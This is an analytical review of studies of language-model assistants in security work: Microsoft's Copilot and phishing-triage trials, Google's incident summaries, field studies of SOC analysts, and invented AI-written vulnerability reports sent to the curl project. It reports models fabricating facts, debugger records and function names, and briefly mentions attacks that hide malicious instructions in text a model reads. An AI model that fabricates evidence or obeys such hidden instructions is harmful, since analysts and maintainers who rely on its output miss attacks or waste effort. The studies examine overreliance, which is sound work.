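- For the incident report, they answered multiple-choice questions about the facts of the incident. Despite the name, this task didn't test how well anyone wrote.
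- For guided response, they answered multiple-choice questions about how to contain and repair the damage.

The researchers gave Copilot to a randomly chosen half of the participants. Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in results to the tool rather than to earlier differences between the groups, according to the glossary in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

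In October 2023, the researchers tested 149 novices with basic IT skills, recruited through the freelance marketplace Upwork. Over the following winter, they tested 147 professionals who worked for Microsoft and other large companies through a staffing agency. Of these, 110 had at least five years of experience.

Each multiple-choice task was worth five points. For the summary, security experts listed 15 key facts, and a language model counted how many of them each essay contained. The researchers did not have the model check for unsupported claims, so an essay with ten of the key facts and three invented claims would get the same content score as one with the ten facts alone.

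### Accuracy with and without Copilot

| Average score | Novices without | Novices with | Professionals without | Professionals with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script analysis (of 5) | 2.87 | 3.84 | 3.54 | 3.97 |
| Incident report (of 5) | 2.88 | 3.59 | 3.15 | 3.13 |
| Guided response (of 5) | 2.70 | 3.87 | 2.95 | 2.97 |
| Overall (of 15) | 7.15 | 9.67 | 9.07 | 9.74 |
| Key facts in summary (of 15) | 5.89 | 10.61 | 4.67 | 6.95 |

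Professionals with Copilot scored 9.74 overall, 7% higher than the 9.07 scored by those without it (p = 0.04). They did 12% better on script analysis (p = 0.01) but showed no clear gain on the incident report (p = 0.88) or the response (p = 0.17). Their summaries contained 49% more of the key facts.

Novices with Copilot scored 35% higher overall, based on the scores in the white paper. Microsoft's page *What Can Copilot's Earliest Users Teach Us About Generative AI at Work* gives a larger figure, 44%, which Edelman (2024) repeats in *Selected Copilot Experiments*, a set of slides from May. The white paper already had revised results by then. According to the white paper, the researchers changed their rules for cleaning the data after circulating a draft in November 2023. The 44% probably comes from that draft.

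The task scores in the table add up to more than the overall score in every column. Calculated from the task scores, the professionals' gain would be 0.43 points instead of 0.67. One possible reason is that the researchers excluded people who scored below random guessing, and may have applied this rule to each task separately. Excluding people by their score also weakens the random assignment. If Copilot raised some careless participants above the cut-off, they stayed in the Copilot group while similar people were removed from the control group, which would make the tool look less helpful than it was.

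### Time saved at equal accuracy

Professionals with Copilot took 22% less time according to the white paper's headline, or 23.1% less in its table. Novices took 26% less. But professionals were 26% slower with Copilot on the response task, which Edelman and colleagues attribute to the assistant often taking more than 20 seconds to open.

These figures are not simple differences between two stopwatch readings. Many novices without Copilot gave up on hard questions, which is quick, so the researchers estimated how long the unaided group would have needed to match the assisted group's accuracy. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, set out the method. They fit a straight line to the unaided group's times and scores, and then calculate:

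Predicted unaided time = α + β × (average score with Copilot)

Time saved = predicted unaided time − average time with Copilot

Here α is where the line starts and β is the extra time that goes with each extra point. This correction is weak because the line compares different people. If slower participants scored higher because they were more conscientious, a hurried participant would not necessarily gain the same points by taking longer. On one set of questions in Bono and Xu's trial, unaided people who took longer scored lower, so the correction made little sense there.

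Users were poor judges of how much time they had saved. Novices with Copilot estimated an average saving of 38 minutes, but the unaided group finished only five minutes later. Some may have been thinking of how long work of the same quality would have taken them alone. Even so, a manager could not have found out how much time the tool saved by asking staff.

### Why novices gained more

An assistant that explains a PowerShell script gives a novice who can't read it the knowledge to answer questions about it, but a professional can often read the script already. Edelman and colleagues add that their tasks closely matched what Copilot was built to do. At work, an analyst first has to decide which script to examine, a skill the trial tested much less.

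They also argue that professionals start from a higher baseline and have less room to improve. This fits script analysis but not the response task, where professionals scored 2.95 without Copilot and novices 2.70. Both groups had plenty of room to improve, yet novices gained 1.17 points with Copilot and professionals gained 0.02. Perhaps the professionals stuck to firm opinions about how to respond to an attack. Experienced pathologists also relied less on an AI's estimates than their less experienced colleagues did. The white paper does not report what Copilot recommended or who followed it, so it cannot confirm or rule out this explanation.

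Novices with Copilot outscored professionals without it, 9.67 to 9.07, but this doesn't show that they were equally good analysts, because the researchers randomly assigned only the tool, not experience, and recruited the two groups separately and at different times. The professionals also had to work without their usual tools. The grading seems to have missed part of what experience adds, since unaided novices included more of the key facts in their essays than unaided professionals did. A professional may leave out a true fact because the reader doesn't need it, while a novice who pastes in the assistant's whole summary gets credit for everything in it.

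### Two trials with administrators

Bono and Xu gave 181 freelancers tasks in managing user accounts and devices, such as finding out why someone could not sign in. Those with Copilot scored 34.5% higher than those without it and took 29.8% less time at equal accuracy. They gained most when they had to write their own answers, reporting about two and a half times as many relevant facts. Less experienced people appeared to gain more accuracy than more experienced people (57% against 43% on sign-in problems), but the difference was not statistically significant. A quarter of the group without Copilot said they had used another AI tool, so the trial measured what Copilot added to the tools people already used.

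Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, tested an agent that suggests rules for who may sign in to a company's systems and under what conditions. Among 162 identity administrators, those with the agent were 48% more accurate and, at equal accuracy, took 43% less time. The largest improvement, 204%, was in finding missing security rules, where the average score rose from 0.15 to 0.46 out of 1. Administrators who trusted the results they reached with the agent would therefore still have left serious gaps. Bono and colleagues state that they did not measure overreliance.

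### A phishing trial with planted errors

Companies ask employees to report suspicious emails, and security analysts must then find the few dangerous ones. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an agent that sorts these reports. Expert graders checked 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported and found 82 harmless and 11 malicious. The agent classified all 93 correctly.

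Bono tested how analysts handled mistakes by changing some of the agent's verdicts and attaching plausible explanations borrowed from similar emails. Each of the 167 analysts judged 25 emails, and the agent's verdict was right for 23 of them. The other two were a malicious email labelled harmless and a harmless email labelled malicious.

Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups:

| Group | Order of the emails | Information about the agent |
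|---|---|---|
| Control (52 people) | Random | None |
| Blind (59 people) | Emails the agent called malicious first | None |
| Aware (56 people) | Emails the agent called malicious first | Verdict, explanation and accuracy |

Analysts in the Aware group read that the agent was right about 80% of the emails it labeled malicious and 95% of those it labeled harmless. Everyone earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless email, and the fastest and most accurate people received more money.

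### Where the 6.5-fold gain came from

Microsoft's product closes the emails that the agent classifies as harmless, so analysts see only the rest. In the trial, analysts judged all 25 emails, and Bono later calculated the results as if they had seen only the flagged ones. By that calculation, the Aware group found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group.

Bono's formula for this gain can be rearranged into three factors:

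Gain = (π / p) × (α / r) × (Tc / Ta)

The first factor is the effect of filtering. Here π is the share of flagged emails that are malicious, and p is the share of all reported emails that are malicious. In the second factor, α is the share of correctly flagged emails that analysts confirm, and r is the share of malicious emails that the control group finds. Tc is the control group's average time per email on its full queue, and Ta is the Aware group's average time per email on its filtered queue.

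| Malicious share of reports | Flagged emails that are malicious | Filtering factor (π / p) | Reported gain | Share of gain from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | 100% | 8.5 | 6.5 | 83% |
| 11.8% | 80% | 6.8 | 5.0 | 78% |
| 20% | 100% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 87% |
| 20% | 80% | 4.0 | 3.1 | 83% |

The top row uses the real emails and the agent's perfect record on them. An analyst who opens only flagged emails then encounters 8.5 times as many malicious ones per email opened. The gain in malicious emails found per minute is smaller, partly because analysts spent longer on each malicious email. If 30% of reports were malicious, the gain would fall to between 2.0 and 2.6, because there would be fewer harmless emails to remove.

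Bono used the Blind group to separate the effect of filtering from that of the agent's advice. Its members saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but without verdicts or explanations. Applying the filter to their answers produced 83% of the gain, so most of it came from hiding emails rather than helping analysts judge them. The verdicts and explanations accounted for the other 17%. Moving the malicious emails to the front of the queue would not have this effect if analysts still had to read the whole queue.

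The 77% gain in verdict accuracy also belongs largely to the agent. Bono measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score rose from 0.53 in the control group to 0.93 in the Aware group. Precision was bound to be perfect because analysts saw only the emails the agent had flagged, and none of those were harmless. The agent alone would have scored 1.00 on these emails, but the analysts lowered the score by dismissing some real attacks. With an agent that had 80% precision and 80% recall, the combined score was 0.77, slightly below the agent's own 0.80.

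The less accurate agent might also let more attacks through. Of every 100 malicious emails, it would close 20 without anyone checking them, and analysts would wrongly dismiss about ten of the other 80. The total would be about 30 missed attacks, compared with 21 in the control group. After adjustment for experience, the estimated loss in recall was four percentage points and not statistically significant (p = 0.50). Bono concludes that the productivity gains did not reduce protection, but the estimated loss exceeds the stated aim of keeping recall within about three points of manual work.

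### When analysts followed the agent

The results from the full queue of 25 emails are the most useful for studying reliance. The table shows how often analysts were right.

| Agent's verdict | Emails per analyst | Control group correct | Aware group correct | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, right | 4 | 82% | 88% | +6 |
| Harmless, right | 19 | 65% | 86% | +21 |
| Malicious, wrong | 1 | 52% | 46% | −6 |
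| Harmless, wrong | 1 | 83% | 54% | −29 |

Bono concludes that analysts did not simply accept the agent's malicious verdicts without checking. They accepted a false alarm 54% of the time, compared with 48% for the control group, which saw no verdict. They also spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group, which suggests they investigated those emails. But each person saw only one false alarm, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the six-point difference runs from −13 to +25 points, so the trial could have missed a considerable effect.

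Analysts in the Aware group missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent had called harmless, compared with 17% in the control group (p = 0.001). On these figures, the agent caused about 29 of every 46 misses, and the analysts would probably have made the other 17 anyway.

Part of this effect could come from the order of the emails. In the Aware group, the mislabelled attack came among 19 harmless emails after the first five, and a long run of harmless emails can make people less watchful. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its results could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono does not report how that group did on the emails with planted errors.

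The analysts may have been sensible to trust the agent, even though doing so let attacks through. Under the scoring rules, calling an email malicious improved an analyst's expected score only if the chance of it being malicious was above 20% (because 4 × 0.2 equals 1 × 0.8). When the agent called an email harmless, it was wrong 5% of the time, so an analyst needed fairly strong evidence to justify disagreeing.

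Bono takes these results as support for hiding emails the agent labels harmless, since analysts tend to agree with it anyway. Yet analysts who saw the agent's wrong verdict still caught 54% of the malicious emails deliberately mislabelled as harmless, and those who saw no verdict caught 83%. The time needed to check these emails is a stronger argument for hiding them. If 11.8% of reports were malicious and the agent had 80% precision and recall, there would be about 745 reports labelled harmless for every 100 malicious emails. At the control group's pace of 2.4 minutes each, checking them without the verdicts would take 30 hours and find about 17 more attacks, or nearly two hours per attack. A bank might consider that worthwhile for its payments department but not elsewhere.

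The trial also doesn't show whether experience protects analysts from the planted errors, because the paper does not break down responses to them by experience. Analysts with less than a year in the job found slightly more of the malicious emails, by eight or nine percentage points, which Bono attributes to their handling more phishing reports in their daily work.

### An average gain and behaviour under error

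Across the whole queue, the figures in the table mean that the Aware group got about 83% of emails right and the control group 68%. A trial that reported only this average would have found a large benefit and no sign that analysts had become much worse at catching one kind of attack. The average combines two effects:

Average gain = a × g − (1 − a) × l

Here a is the share of cases the agent gets right, g is the improvement in those cases, and l is the loss when the agent is wrong. The agent was right in 92% of cases. Its right verdicts improved accuracy by an average of 18.4 points, and its wrong ones reduced it by 17.5. The net gain is 0.92 × 18.4 − 0.08 × 17.5 = 15.5 points. Wrong verdicts changed accuracy about as much as right ones, but they were rare, so they lowered the average by only 1.4 points.

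If g and l stayed the same, even an agent that was wrong half the time would show a tiny average gain. The formula also counts every mistake equally, although a missed attack can do far more harm than an unnecessary investigation. A security team therefore needs to know l as well as the average. The 2024 trials cannot provide l, because Edelman and colleagues planted no errors and did not separate the cases where Copilot was right from those where it was wrong. The professionals' gain of 0.67 points could come from an assistant that seldom misled anyone, or from one that often helped people but sometimes badly misled them.

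An average from one session may also change as people get used to the tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, divide the effect of a tool after repeated use into two parts:

Effect after repeated use = effect at first use + effect of habituation

Participants in Microsoft's trials used an unfamiliar tool for a session of an hour or two, while a security analyst may use the same one for years. Habituation can be harmful, if people gradually stop checking the tool's answers, or useful, if they learn which kinds to doubt. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes. They recommend starting and withdrawing the tool at different times for different users, which also shows how well people work after losing it, compared with people who never had it.

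### How much the sponsor matters

Microsoft makes the products, employs the researchers and benefits from good results. Random assignment limits the resulting bias, because the company could not give the tool to the better analysts, and it gives good reason to believe that the tools improved scores on these tasks. But the company chose the tasks, the questions, the grading and the comparison. A test built around what an assistant does well will favour the assistant even if the researchers analyse the results honestly.

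The research papers are more candid than the advertising. Edelman and colleagues report the slower response task and the novices' overestimates of the time they had saved, and Bono planted errors that made Microsoft's own agent look worse. In an infographic, Microsoft calls the professionals' results "astounding" and leaves out the slower task. In a later brochure, it says the additional facts in the summaries lead to "more accurate and actionable reports", although the grader had not checked for false statements.

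Microsoft has since renamed the phishing agent the Security Alert Triage Agent and begun extending it to alerts about user accounts and cloud services. Microsoft's documentation cites the agent's performance in "controlled evaluations". Bono's trial covered only emails. An analyst who can spot a fake invoice the agent missed may find it much harder to notice a stolen login in a cloud service's records.

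## Language models in working security teams

Microsoft chose the tasks for its trials and knew the right answers. In a working security team, analysts decide when to consult a model, and often nobody finds out whether an alert was harmless. Researchers who study such teams can record what analysts ask, how much of a model's text they keep and what they think of it, but can seldom tell whether the resulting decisions were correct.

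### Incident summaries at Google

Google's analysts close each investigation with a short summary that colleagues, auditors and lawyers may later read. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could write these summaries. The study used 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten each of malware, phishing, exposed credentials, break-ins to cloud servers, and coin mining, in which criminals use someone else's computers to generate cryptocurrency. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model by 2024 standards, wrote its own summary of each incident from the investigators' notes.

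Eighteen Google analysts took part, 12 of whom had more than ten years of experience. In the first experiment, 15 of them read the notes on an incident and chose between two unlabeled summaries, the original written by a human and one written by the model. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%). The preference was strongest for malware (33 of 42) and disappeared for phishing (20 of 41) and coin mining (21 of 43).

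The analysts also explained each choice, and the researchers sorted the explanations by theme. One explanation could mention several.

| Theme | Model's summary worse | Model's summary better |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 89 (42%) | 9 (4%) |
| Completeness | 73 (35%) | 87 (41%) |
| Length | 35 (17%) | 23 (11%) |
| Readability | 5 (2%) | 29 (14%) |

The model did worst on factual accuracy. One summary implied that security software had blocked some malware before it ran, when the first stage had already run. Another gave Google's internal codename for the incident as the name of the malware. The model also added a made-up, reassuring detail that the owner of a compromised project was working to improve security.

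The model often left out details that an analyst wanted, but slightly more often it included useful ones that the human author had omitted. Its instructions may explain some of the gaps. It was told to write two or three sentences that a junior colleague could follow, without technical words or code, and the analysts wanted technical details such as what was on the compromised machine.

The 42% is the share of comparisons in which an analyst mentioned a factual problem, and each of the model's 50 summaries appeared in about four comparisons. Nobody checked every sentence, so the figure leaves out errors the analysts overlooked. Some complaints may also have been mistaken. One participant accused a human-written summary of containing "hallucinations", apparently believing a machine had written it.

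### What the editors corrected

In the second experiment, 15 analysts wrote 67 summaries from scratch and produced another 75 by editing the model's drafts. They reported correcting factual errors in 44 of the 75 drafts (59%) and adding details to 54 (72%). The median edit changed 27% of the text, but analysts changed less than 1% of the text in about a quarter of the drafts.

Experienced analysts therefore caught many of the model's mistakes, but the study does not show what share they caught, because Kramer and colleagues did not count the errors that remained after editing. Someone who knew each incident would have had to mark every error in the draft and check which ones were still in the edited version. The researchers could not do this because Google withheld the investigation records from them for security reasons.

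The researchers did ask two more analysts to compare the edited drafts with the original human summaries. In 150 comparisons, the two preferred the edited draft 116 times (77%) and the original 17 times, and saw no difference 17 times. Part of this preference may be due to working conditions rather than the model, because analysts wrote the original summaries during ordinary work, perhaps in a hurry, while the editors knew they were in a study. It would have been fairer to compare the edited drafts with the 67 summaries that analysts wrote from scratch under the same conditions, but the researchers did not do this. The edited drafts were also longer, with a median of 345 characters against 264 for the originals.

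The editors were less impressed. Of the 13 who answered a survey, five thought they produced better summaries by editing the model's drafts, five thought they did better from scratch, and three saw no difference. Kramer and colleagues suggest that the model's errors were rarer or milder than the editors feared. But the two judges may have overlooked errors that the editors had learned to expect.

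Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average, 19% less than the 310 seconds for writing from scratch, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.208). Both figures include time spent reading about an unfamiliar incident, which an analyst who had just investigated it would not need. The analysts found editing easier than writing from scratch for 36 of the 75 drafts and harder for 13. One analyst explained that a correct draft was a great help, but that fixing a draft with invented facts took longer than writing a new summary.

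### What 45 analysts asked GPT-4

Australia's national science agency, CSIRO (2025), analysed a ten-month trial at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. Forty-five analysts in Ireland and Canada put more than 3,000 questions to GPT-4. Most concerned routine, low-risk work, such as interpreting technical data, editing text and analysing malware code. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) gives the total as 3,090 and reports that 31% of the questions were about understanding commands. Analysts asked an average of about seven questions each per month, although some may have asked far more than others.

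Only 4% of the requests asked for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious. CSIRO concludes that analysts preferred evidence and context to support their own decisions, and that language models can therefore strengthen analysts' autonomy. The 4% figure is good evidence of how analysts phrased their questions, but much weaker evidence that they reached their own conclusions, because a model's explanation can also settle a case.

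Suppose an analyst asks GPT-4 what a command does. The answer describes a check for software updates but omits that the command also downloads a second program, so the analyst closes the alert as harmless. A researcher reading the log would count this request for an explanation among the 96% in which the human kept the decision, even though the model's mistake led the analyst to close the alert.

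A researcher cannot tell from the log alone whether the analyst believed the answer, checked it or ignored it. Adding the analyst's final decision would help, but an analyst can decide correctly despite a bad answer or wrongly despite a good one. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers would have to match each answer with what the analyst did next and have someone independently investigate the same alert.

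Another possible reason so few people asked for verdicts is that a general-purpose chatbot cannot see a customer's network, so it cannot tell whether a login at three in the morning is normal there. If so, the 4% reflects the limits of the tool more than the caution of its users, and the share could be much higher with an agent that can search the logs itself.

CSIRO did not report how the analysts' use of GPT-4 changed over the ten months. It left that question to a further study, which was to use two years of data and the analysts' own accounts. Growing dependence could appear in that data as more requests for verdicts or fewer follow-up questions after a first answer, but the total for the whole trial would not show either trend.

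### Over-reliance as a worry

Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations, all of whom had experience with language models. They included analysts, engineers, managers and "red teamers", who attack their own organisation to find its weaknesses. Each rated the likelihood and impact of five risks, and over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews.

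The practitioners most feared that an analyst would trust a wrong all-clear and miss an attack. SOC staff have traditionally complained more about false alarms. A majority now wanted language models to err on the side of raising an alarm and leave the final check to people, although this would give analysts back some of the work the models were supposed to save them.

The ranking depends partly on the questions, and an open question might have produced a different order. The researchers supplied the list of risks and defined over-reliance as excessive dependence that may reduce necessary oversight, so few security managers would call it harmless. When participants raised a risk unprompted, it was often an attack on the model itself, such as malicious instructions hidden in text that the model reads.

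A few practitioners admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. This is evidence of actual behaviour, but nobody recorded how often they skipped verification or whether an attack succeeded as a result.

Thurner and colleagues labelled each claim as either drawn from experience or anticipated. One manager worried that a team whose model works well might skip one review, then another, until the model was making decisions without anyone noticing and attacks were missed. The researchers labelled this claim as anticipated. The same manager had experienced false alarms from a model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft because it lacked information about the company's routine.

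Many of the proposed safeguards were also not yet in use. Participants in almost every interview mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, which supplies the model with relevant documents before it answers, but only one reported using it. Many wanted models to give reasons and sources so analysts could check them. Others objected that citations are sometimes unreliable and that a model can produce persuasive arguments for a wrong answer.

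### An agent in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork at a large university, where two doctoral students worked as Tier 1 analysts and built an AI agent around the team's routine. The study also records what analysts did with the agent's conclusions. Given an alert, the agent searches the logs, looks up internet addresses in threat intelligence services, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a report. It can read the university's systems but cannot change anything in them. It ran on the security operations center's own hardware, mostly with GLM-4.7-Flash, a model small enough to run on a single machine.

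Six analysts used the agent voluntarily on 108 tickets (records of individual alerts) between late April and the end of July 2026. Three of them handled 100 of the tickets. The analysts reused at least part of the agent's text on 98 tickets (91%), and on 35 they filed it verbatim. They accepted its judgement less often, agreeing with its verdict on 72 tickets (67%) and keeping its recommendation on 74 (69%).

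The published counts are detailed enough to work out how the verdicts changed:

| Agent's draft verdict | Analyst filed benign | Analyst filed uncertain | Analyst filed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them to less serious ones. Local knowledge explains many of these changes. Fifteen of the 26 tickets that went from uncertain to benign involved the same kind of alert, about a service that can make a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often set this up on a campus network, information the agent lacked.

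This fits what security managers had expected. Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 security experts, mostly senior managers, for *Navigating Autonomy*. The experts were happy for AI to monitor and analyse large amounts of data, but they wanted people to bring knowledge of the organisation to the final decision.

Banstola and colleagues argue that their observations ease the concern about overtrust. The analysts changed verdicts they disagreed with, supplied missing evidence by hand on 12 tickets and added their own screenshots on 51. One analyst asked where a web address came from and found that the agent had made it up. These actions show that the analysts did check the agent's work, but catching one fabrication is little evidence of how many others they missed.

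The table also shows that analysts accepted all 38 of the agent's benign verdicts, although they readily overruled it when they thought it had overstated a threat. The benign verdicts may all have been correct, but nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the records would not reveal a missed attack, the error that practitioners fear most.

The 38 agreements prove little, as a rough calculation shows. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts missed 46% of the malicious emails that an agent had labelled harmless. Suppose the university's agent wrongly cleared two attacks, and its users had the same 46% chance of missing each one, independently of the other. The chance that they would miss both is 0.46 × 0.46 = 0.21, so about one time in five the table would look the same even though two attacks had got through.

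### Why analysts adopted the tools

The university's analysts used the agent on only three tickets in the first four weeks. They normally attached screenshots of their evidence to a report, but the agent gave them only text. One analyst insisted on repeating its searches by hand. The researchers then made the agent attach a screenshot of each page it consulted, and over the last four weeks analysts used it on 48% of the SOC's tickets. Growing familiarity with the agent and a new report layout in July may also have contributed to the increase.

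A screenshot is better evidence than a sentence from the model because the text-only model could not have fabricated the picture. An analyst can see at a glance what a threat intelligence service reported about an address. But screenshots do not show what the agent failed to look up, so an investigation can be incomplete even if all its screenshots are genuine.

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time. The evidence for this is thin, because the SOC had no record of how long analysts spent on tickets without the agent. The comparison uses the analysts' own estimates:

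| Analyst | Median time with the agent | Analyst's estimate without it |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes; up to an hour for a new kind of ticket |
| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for routine tickets; 20 to 30 for complex ones |

The measured times include interruptions, so the true saving could be larger than the table shows. But analysts chose which tickets to give the agent and may have picked easy ones. People can also misjudge such savings badly, as the novices did in Microsoft's first trial.

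In a similar project at a multinational company, researchers spent six months working remotely with its SOC and building tools for its staff. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes how 18 participants responded. One tool wrote search queries for the company's logs. Its first version relied almost entirely on examples from the vendor's website and could not take in details of the alert, so it filled the search fields with generic or invented values. Analysts said the tool disrupted their work. They used it more after the researchers added examples from the team's own investigations and a box for log data.

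The analysts treated the tools' output as provisional. They considered whether they could inspect it quickly, whether similar inputs gave consistent results, and whether checking it took more effort than it saved. Hahn and colleagues recorded how useful people found the tools but did not measure how accurate their decisions were. Greater use could therefore mean either that people can check the output easily or that they have stopped checking it.

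At both sites, the people who built the tools worked closely with the analysts and could fix problems as they arose. A team that buys a finished product may find it harder to get problems fixed, so its staff might reject the product or put up with its faults.

### From sorting alerts to judging explanations

The University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* describes interviews that Raghvendra Singh, a doctoral candidate in management, held with 32 security professionals. An AI wrote this summary and a member of staff edited it. According to the summary, AI tools leave analysts with fewer alerts to sort, but each remaining case comes with explanations, confidence scores and evidence to evaluate. Singh calls this burden "explanation load".

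The professionals said they also consider whether they could defend a decision to a regulator, a lawyer or an auditor. When an analyst disagrees with the AI, their organisations may require a second opinion, the approval of two people, or a written record of why the analyst overrode it. Such a record is useful if the decision later proves wrong. But requiring paperwork only for disagreement encourages analysts to agree with the AI, as does making a severity score harder to change than to accept. An employer could reduce this pressure by also asking for written reasons in a random sample of cases where the analyst accepted the AI's answer.

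Interviews are good evidence that people experience their work differently, but they do not show how much time analysts spend on explanations or whether the explanations improve decisions. Hahn and colleagues cite an earlier deployment of a tool that explained its output. Analysts made little use of it, and it did not make them more accurate.

In Google's survey, however, seven of the 13 analysts found it more mentally demanding to write a summary from scratch than to edit the model's draft, while four found editing more demanding. Those who disliked editing complained mainly about having to check the facts. One thought this would be easier for an incident they had investigated themselves. Checking may therefore be hardest when the AI has done the whole investigation and the analyst is new to the case.

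### Whether junior analysts gain or lose skill

Some practitioners believe AI lets junior staff take on harder work sooner. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees told Thurner and colleagues that the company uses a language model to generate training material and tests for new analysts, and that onboarding had become much faster. An engineer at another organisation said junior staff could query a knowledge base, which left senior staff more time for other work. In the study by Hahn and colleagues, a new recruit regularly began investigations with a tool that suggests the root cause of an alert, and thought it could help train others. One of the university's analysts said the agent took over boring procedures and left more time to examine a ticket in depth.

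These people had used the tools they described, so their accounts are more informative than predictions. But none of the accounts includes a test of what junior analysts could do afterwards. Microsoft's first trial measured a large gain in novices' accuracy, but only while they had the assistant. Doing harder work with help is easy to confuse with learning, and it is valuable to an employer even if the person learns nothing.

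Other practitioners fear that juniors who rely on AI won't get the practice they need to learn to check its work. One analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues compared this to people forgetting how to read a paper map, and expected a generation of staff who could not work without a language model. Some participants argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, which would mean that juniors, who gain the most from its help, are also the least able to tell when it is wrong.

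The evidence that security workers lose skill is weaker still. None of these studies measured a decline, and the researchers labelled the one the analyst warned about as anticipated. The closest measurement is still the small decline in clinicians' unaided tumour detection after their clinics introduced AI. People might also lose the benefits of writing summaries themselves. An analyst at Google said they valued writing them because it forced them to step back from the details and check that they had followed every lead. They also remembered the case better afterwards.

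The university gave the agent only to analysts whom managers considered experienced, all with at least six months in the SOC, so that users would be less likely to miss its errors. The deployment therefore cannot show how beginners would have used the agent.

AI's effect on what newcomers learn depends largely on whether the tasks it takes over taught them anything. Copying an address from one browser tab to another probably teaches little, but a newcomer who investigates hundreds of alerts may learn what is normal on a particular network, such as students making their computers reachable from outside. The university's analysts used this kind of knowledge to correct the agent, and they had worked in the SOC for months before they received the agent.

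Analysts may not learn much from manual work either if they seldom hear which of their decisions were wrong. Training juniors on old cases with known outcomes could give them more useful feedback than the live queue, whether or not a language model runs the training.

The same analyst might close harder tickets with AI and become worse at noticing its errors, so both sides could be right. Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment in which senior and junior analysts sort alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model. That would show who catches errors now, but not how the ability develops. To study that, an employer could randomly assign new recruits to start with or without AI. Six months later, both groups would investigate the same cases, some without AI and some with an AI whose output contained planted errors. If the recruits who started with AI did worse only on the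 cases without it, the employer would mainly need a plan for outages. If they also missed more of the planted errors, the employer would have reason to let recruits practise by hand first.

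## AI-written vulnerability reports sent to the curl project

The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data over networks, receive vulnerability reports from strangers who search its code with language models. Unlike an employer, the maintainers cannot decide how these people use AI or have someone check their work before they submit it. In 2025, fewer than one in twenty of the reports the maintainers received described a real vulnerability. By autumn 2026, invented reports had almost disappeared, but the maintainers could barely keep up with the number of well-founded ones.

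curl is both a command-line tool and a library, libcurl, which other programs use to send and fetch data. It runs on more than 30 billion devices, according to SC Media's *Curl fixes 18 vulnerabilities, including a 25-year-old bug*. The code is open source, so anyone can read it and look for flaws.

### How outsiders report a flaw

Daniel Stenberg (2025), curl's founder and lead developer, describes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* how the project handled vulnerability reports at the time. Reporters described suspected flaws privately on HackerOne. A security team of seven experienced maintainers then examined each claim, tried any test code and questioned the reporter. This took anywhere from hours to several days and usually occupied more than one maintainer.

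The team can reject the report, treat it as an ordinary bug, or confirm it as a vulnerability. A bug is any fault in the program, and it counts as a vulnerability only if an attacker could use it to harm someone. The team rates confirmed vulnerabilities as low, medium, high or critical, and doesn't use CVSS.

A bug bounty pays people who report confirmed vulnerabilities. curl launched its programme in April 2019, and by late 2024 it was paying roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one. Submitting a report was free, even if it was rejected. By the time the project ended the bounty in January 2026, researchers had earned more than $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities.

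### A buffer overflow that did not exist

On 28 December 2023, a HackerOne user reported a buffer overflow in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections. The report was in good English and included technical details and a proposed fix. The user had a decent reputation on the site, and Stenberg thought the report looked better than the average first report.

Stenberg sent a standard reply and began to read the code. Nineteen minutes later he had read it three times without finding the overflow, so he asked where and how it would happen. The replies contained more invented details, and he closed the report that afternoon. The reporter had apparently neither traced the overflow through the code nor triggered it by running curl. Stenberg could not be certain that a language model had written the replies, but he saw several signs that one had.

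In May 2025, another reporter claimed to have found memory corruption and attached an analysis that cited a function called ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame. Stenberg answered that no such function existed. The reporter could have discovered this by searching the code for the name.

In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) analyzes a false report of a crash in curl. The report included the record of a session in a debugger, a tool for watching a program as it runs, and the values the processor supposedly held when curl crashed. The session and the values were made up, and the crash does not happen. A language model can easily invent a debugger record because it is plain text, unlike the screenshots that the university's AI agent attached to its reports, so a maintainer has to repeat the test before relying on the record.

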